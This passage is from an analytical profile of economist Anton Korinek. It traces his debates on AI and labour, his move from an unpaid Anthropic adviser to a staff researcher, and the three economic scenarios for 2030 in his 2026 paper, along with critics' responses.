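The paper disclosed that Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon all give money to Brookings. It shows little sign of donor influence, since it recommended tighter scrutiny of such companies. Vipra and Korinek also declared that they had no financial ties of their own to interested companies, but this was before Korinek's work for Anthropic. In a later version, *Concentrating Intelligence*, they added a warning that control of transformative AI could bring an unprecedented accumulation of power.

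### The argument with Acemoglu

Korinek hosted Daron Acemoglu at Brookings on December 13, 2021, to discuss Acemoglu's paper *Harms of AI*. According to Brookings' *The promises and risks of artificial intelligence* (2021), Acemoglu argued that unregulated AI could weaken competition and privacy, increase inequality without making workers more productive, and damage democratic debate. He thought AI could bring growth and shared prosperity with proper regulation.

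The two returned to the subject on April 25, 2024, in a webinar with Daniel Susskind, who wrote *A World Without Work*, and Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. According to the transcript, Brookings' *Work in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they differed widely on how fast change would come. Korinek estimated that AI had made him at least 15 or 20% more productive. Acemoglu jokingly offered him 5%, and expected no massive effects on the labour market within two years. Wald cited early studies in which AI mostly helped workers rather than replacing them.

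Acemoglu thought AI's long-run effect on jobs was a matter of choice. He urged companies to abandon their "obsession with artificial general intelligence" and build tools that would help teachers, nurses and electricians do more. Susskind thought the immediate problem was a shortage of suitable jobs, because people may lack the skills for new work, live in the wrong place or not want to do it. Later in the century, he thought, there might not be enough demand for human work overall.

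Susskind also doubted that governments could steer the technology reliably, because a system designed to help doctors recognise skin cancer might become so good that the doctor only gets in the way. Acemoglu accepted that there would be mistakes, but pointed to clean energy, where public support had worked despite some wasted money. He thought it was already obvious that automated teaching would be bad for teachers and that tools for diagnosing pupils' difficulties would be better.

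As moderator, Korinek pressed Acemoglu for specific policies. Acemoglu said there was no silver bullet and mentioned tax incentives, subsidies, prizes and a stronger regulatory role for government. Korinek asked Susskind what would prepare the world for very different futures. Susskind suggested more redistribution by the state and "leisure policies" to help people find purpose outside work. Korinek told all three that he recommended scenario planning, which means preparing for several possible futures instead of only one.

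Acemoglu liked the idea, provided that technology leaders put their predictions on record and accepted consequences if the predictions proved wrong, such as a wealth tax if inequality grew more than they had hoped. Korinek was short of time and moved on to Wald without taking up the proposal.

Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, objected more directly to planning for distant possibilities. In *Policies for the future of work should be based on its past*, Furman (2024) wanted policy to rest on the present and recent past, which economists can evaluate, and not on "highly speculative guesses". He still thought policymakers should act, but he rejected the hope of reshaping algorithms, which puts him at odds with Acemoglu as well as Korinek.

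Korinek answers that expecting the future to resemble the past is also a guess. He and Juelfs point out that wages have risen with technology for only about 250 years, and that living standards barely changed for most people before then. He told Pethokoukis that it was "prudent and reasonable" to prepare for machines largely replacing human labour by the second half of this century. Their indexed basic income partly meets Furman's objection, because it would grow only if income shifted away from workers. It would still need taxes and an administration from the start, and Furman could fairly ask whether that money would do more good in existing programmes.

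It does less to satisfy Acemoglu, who would rather prevent the loss of good jobs than compensate people for it. Korinek and Juelfs also favour steering technology towards helping workers, but only while wages remain an important source of income.

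## From unpaid adviser to employee at Anthropic

In February 2025 Anthropic began publishing the Economic Index, a series of reports on how people in different occupations and places use its Claude models. On April 28 it announced an Economic Advisory Council, which would suggest where to extend the Index and advise on how AI affects jobs, growth and the wider economy. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Forms Council to Explore AI's Economic Implications* lists eight members: Korinek, Tyler Cowen of George Mason University, Oeindrila Dube and John List of the University of Chicago, John Horton of MIT, Ioana Marinescu of the University of Pennsylvania, Silvana Tenreyro of the London School of Economics, and Tomas Philipson, a former acting chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers.

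By June, the Darden School counted ten members on the council. In *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council*, Hendrick mentioned an economist from the Wharton School, which was not among the institutions in the April announcement. Anthropic had planned to expand the council, so it had probably added members by then.

Korinek told Hendrick that he would guide research on AI and labour markets and comment on Anthropic's assessments of its economic impact, so that they would "capture the full picture". He also hoped to tell decision-makers about the "economic implications of what they are creating". Hendrick explained that Korinek took no pay so that he could stay independent as a researcher.

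### What the council left behind

Anthropic next launched the Economic Futures Program, which Semafor's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact* dates to June 27, 2025. The company offered outside researchers grants of up to $50,000 and free use of its models, and planned policy meetings in Washington and London. Its announcement mentioned neither the council nor Korinek, so there is no basis for crediting him with the program.

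Anthropic's October 14 policy post, *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), is better evidence. It lists nine ideas, arranged by how badly AI might disrupt work, and attributes several to council members. Cowen backed faster permits for energy projects, Marinescu wanted "AI insurance" for people who lose their jobs, and Horton supported value-added taxes.

Korinek and his Virginia colleague Lee Lockwood contributed a set of possible taxes on AI itself. AI companies measure and bill their models' work in tokens, which are short fragments of text. A token tax would fall on the people who buy that work, and Korinek and Lockwood thought it might suit an economy in which humans still do most of the consuming. If AI systems came to use much of the economy's resources themselves, a tax on human customers would miss most of the activity. Governments might then have to tax computing hardware,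 even though this would discourage investment, because they would have few other ways to capture the gains.

Anthropic wrote that such taxes deserved serious study even though they would reduce its own revenue and profits. It also wrote that the nine ideas did not necessarily represent its positions. Anthropic clearly listened to Korinek, but there is no sign that his advice changed a decision. There is little other public record of the council.

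### Joining the staff

On March 11, 2026, Anthropic launched the Anthropic Institute, an internal research group led by co-founder Jack Clark. It brought together the teams that test the limits of Anthropic's models, study their social effects and track their economic impact. Korinek was one of three founding hires the company named. He was to take leave from Virginia and lead work on how transformative AI could reshape economic activity. By September his title was head of transformative AI economic studies, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026).

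Anthropic's own announcement shows that it hired Korinek in March, although Tiku (2026), in a July Washington Post report, *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, counted him among three professors hired by Google and Anthropic "since May".

| | Council member, from April 2025 | Employee, from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | None | Paid post; terms not public |
| Duties | Guide research and comment on Anthropic's assessments | Lead research on transformative AI |
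| Internal data | No public account of any access | Works in an institute with access to internal information |
| Publication | Free to publish as a university professor | Publishes through the Institute; rules on approval not public |

On pay, Tiku reports only that such jobs generally pay more than a university post and may include company stock. Korinek's duties probably resemble those in Anthropic's advert for a similar post, *Transformative AI Research Economist, Economic Research*. The company wanted someone to model economies with no historical precedent and to ground the projections in data on millions of interactions with its AI.

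Control over publication is the least clear of the four. When it launched the Institute, Anthropic promised to report "candidly" on what it learned but did not explain who could delay or stop a paper. When Korinek was a council member, the University of Virginia paid his salary, and he could criticise Anthropic without asking anyone at the company.

It is unclear whether he formally left the council. Brookings still listed him as a member in mid-March 2026, and UVA Darden still did in August. The council apparently still exists, since the Kleinman Center's *Ioana Marinescu*, a biography of a fellow member, also mentioned it in August. In September, Cole described Korinek's research post at Anthropic but didn't mention the council. An employee would be an odd outside adviser, so the biographies that list him as a member are most likely out of date.

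### Three scenarios for 2030

Six months after the hiring announcement, Korinek and four colleagues published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which models what AI might do to the US economy by the start of 2030. They attach no probabilities to their three scenarios. They want people who disagree about AI to be able to point to the number they disagree about.

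As in Korinek's earlier model with Suh, jobs are bundles of tasks. *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's interactive version of the model, uses a nurse as its example. AI may chart a patient's vital signs by itself and help her draft discharge instructions, but it can't bathe the patient. It may also create work for her, such as checking how well an AI system sorts incoming patients by urgency.

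Two inputs determine how much work involves AI: the share of tasks AI can affect, and the share of that work people use it for. In mid-2026 Korinek and colleagues put these at 14% and 10%, so AI was involved in about 1.4% of all work. Other inputs set how much more productive AI makes each task, how often it works without a person, and how many new tasks appear for people.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
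|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Adoption on those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work involving AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
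| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

"Cognitive" occupations are management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62.4% of workers. AI affects everyone else, from electricians to cooks, only indirectly because the model leaves out advances in robotics. The division is crude, since the technical paper counts nurses as cognitive workers, yet the interactive version suggests nursing as a job that displaced programmers might move into.

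The step from inputs to output is simple enough to check by hand. The overall productivity gain is roughly

labour share × capability × adoption × gain per task

with the gain per task in logarithms. In the substantial scenario that is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.45, or about 3%. Higher productivity attracts investment, which makes the capital stock 13.8% larger than it would be without AI. Since capital accounts for about two fifths of output, this adds roughly another five points and brings GDP to 8.3% above the path without AI.

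In the paper's model, unemployment comes from the difficulty of changing occupation. The paper assumes that in normal times, a cognitive worker's search for a job outside cognitive work is 17% as effective as a search within it. In the extreme scenario the figure is 4%, because managers and professionals change fields less readily than office staff and many people would be trying at once. As a result, 17.9% of cognitive workers are unemployed by 2030 in that scenario.

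Even in the extreme scenario, the model cannot produce the explosive growth described in Korinek's paper on automating AI research, because research cannot automate further tasks and an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks leaves human work as a bottleneck. Faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030 in this scenario. Korinek and colleagues call these effects a likely lower bound, and more than one outside reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

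The team surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. The median respondent expected AI to match professionals at six of eight tasks by 2030, from writing routine emails to harder work, but expected people to use it for only 40% of what it could do. When the team put the answers into the model, the median GDP gain was 8.6%, close to the substantial scenario. Opinions varied widely, and 40% thought AI would never make a Nobel-level discovery. The survey is useful as a record of expectations, but it isn't evidence that the substantial scenario is more likely.

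Almost all the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two would show how fast capabilities, adoption and productivity were rising (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026).

### Who gains in the extreme case

Suppose that without AI the economy would produce 100 in 2030, of which workers would receive 60 and owners of capital 40. In the extreme scenario it produces 132.4 and the labour share is 45.2%, so workers receive about 59.8, almost exactly what they would have received without AI. Practically all the extra output goes to owners of capital, who receive 72.6, a gain of 81%.

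Although the total holds steady, its division among workers changes greatly. Without AI, cognitive workers would have earned about 37.4 of the 60. With AI, they earn 31% less, or about 25.8, because their wages are lower and there are far fewer jobs. Workers in other occupations gain nearly as much as the cognitive group loses, and their combined pay rises by about half. The loss is also uneven within the cognitive group, since some workers take a pay cut and others have no job.

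Korinek and his colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together, would restore the cognitive group's income. The rest of the economy would still be more than 20% better off. However, the researchers know of no precedent for compensation on that scale after a technological change.

The near-tie between 60 and 59.8 also depends on how strongly investment responds to returns. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1% rise in the rental price of capital increases its supply by about 3%. If supply rose by only 1%, the same AI would raise GDP by 21.3% and cut the labour share to 41.2%, leaving workers with about 50. If investors supplied unlimited capital at today's return, workers would receive about 70. The same AI could therefore lower or raise total labour income by a sixth, depending on the supply of capital.

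The results also depend on how wages adjust. If cognitive wages adjusted at once, they would end up 42% lower than without AI, but only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages hardly adjusted, those who kept their jobs would earn slightly more than without AI, but unemployment among cognitive workers would reach 24%.

The economist Alex Tabarrok saw the steady total as support for his view that pay need not fall when labour's share does, a point also made in Korinek's survey with Trammell. In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026), he extended the model to ten years and found that workers as a group would need a net transfer only in the modest scenario. In the other two, growth would make up for their smaller share.

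He also thought the paper was too pessimistic about adjustment. Much of it happens as people retire and others start work. A retiring accountant need not retrain as a nurse, for example, if a young person chooses nursing over accounting. Governments could also tax consumption more and labour less. When workers receive 45% of income and account for about 45% of consumption, each dollar of tax shifted from labour to consumption leaves them 55 cents better off. Governments have also paid large sums quickly before. US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5% of GDP in 2020, and after abolishing slavery Britain paid slaveowners compensation worth about 5% of GDP.

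Tabarrok is right about the arithmetic, but his precedents are much smaller than 9% of GDP. One was also a single payment, whereas displaced workers would need support for years. He concedes that retirement and entry do little by 2030. His case is stronger over a decade, provided investment responds as readily as the paper assumes.

Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) gives another reason to treat the totals with caution. The model calculates what the economy can produce, but not whether anyone can afford to buy it. Mass layoffs would reduce spending, which could cause further layoffs. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge the omission. The drop in spending matters little in the modest scenario but could make the extreme one considerably worse.

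### The argument over company economists

Like Korinek, other prominent economists joined AI companies in 2026. Chad Jones, who co-wrote the scenarios paper and spoke in GovAI's 2020 seminar on growth, also went to Anthropic, and Alexander Imas of the University of Chicago went to Google. All three are on leave from their universities. Tiku asked people who follow the industry what the public might lose.

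Molly Kinder, a former Brookings researcher who now runs an organisation concerned with AI and workers, expected the new hires to push for more data and gave Anthropic credit for sharing what it had. But she worried that they might no longer speak freely. She said that few economists know the technology well and also have the public's trust, so any who stop speaking out are hard to replace.

Stephen Casper of Harvard's Kennedy School thought that researchers who hope to work for a company may avoid subjects and recommendations it would dislike, so the damage could start before anyone changed jobs. His objection applies to unpaid advisers too, because refusing a fee does not remove the prospect of a job. Korinek went from the council to the staff in less than a year. No evidence shows that this prospect influenced him, and the taxes he suggested while on the council would have cost Anthropic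 money.

Brad Carson was blunter, saying that Exxon would not let its employees write whatever they wanted about climate change and that he expected AI companies to behave the same way. He said former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers would not let them publish. He did not name the employers, so it is unclear whether Anthropic was one of them. Carson chairs a political fundraising group that Anthropic backs, so he is not a reflexive opponent of the company.

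Clark had already given the company's answer on a podcast in May, saying that the Institute's research would "produce better data for the world" even when the findings about AI were negative. The scenarios paper is some support for that, because an AI company published a scenario under its own name with nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed. But it isn't a hard test, since the same scenario makes Anthropic's product look enormously valuable. A finding that Claude was already causing layoffs, or a study of the concentrated AI markets Korinek warned about at Brookings, would be more awkward to publish.

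The usual argument for joining is access to data that outsiders can't see. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research for a time and left in May, doubted that such data could predict job losses. A worker's conversations with a chatbot don't show whether the employer is about to replace that worker. The scenarios paper partly supports her view. Its starting values for what AI can affect and how often AI works alone came from Claude usage, but Anthropic had already published those figures. The adoption figures came from Census Bureau surveys, and the values for 2030 are assumptions, so an economist at Virginia could have built much of the same model.

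Influence inside the company may be a better reason. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist and another of the paper's authors, told a Harvard forum in September that his team wanted to help the company weigh public benefit against commercial interest. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026), the team is exploring whether Anthropic can steer its technology towards helping workers instead of replacing them, though McCrory admitted he did not know whether this was possible. Korinek had long recommended that governments steer technology in this way.

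In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) went further and supported government rules to manage the pace of displacement if unemployment reached about 10% and the economy could no longer adapt. It wanted the rules to cover every firm, since a company that slowed down alone would lose business to its rivals. Unemployment in the extreme scenario, at 11.9%, would exceed that level. The framework's economic case cites a 2026 paper by Korinek and Stiglitz on steering technological progress. Korinek had been on the staff for about three months by then, but Anthropic had consulted him for much longer and could have cited the paper even if it hadn't hired him.

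Jason Furman, who had earlier objected to basing policy on speculative guesses, moderated the Harvard forum. He ended it by asking McCrory to come back and explain which of Anthropic's forecasts had been wrong, and why.
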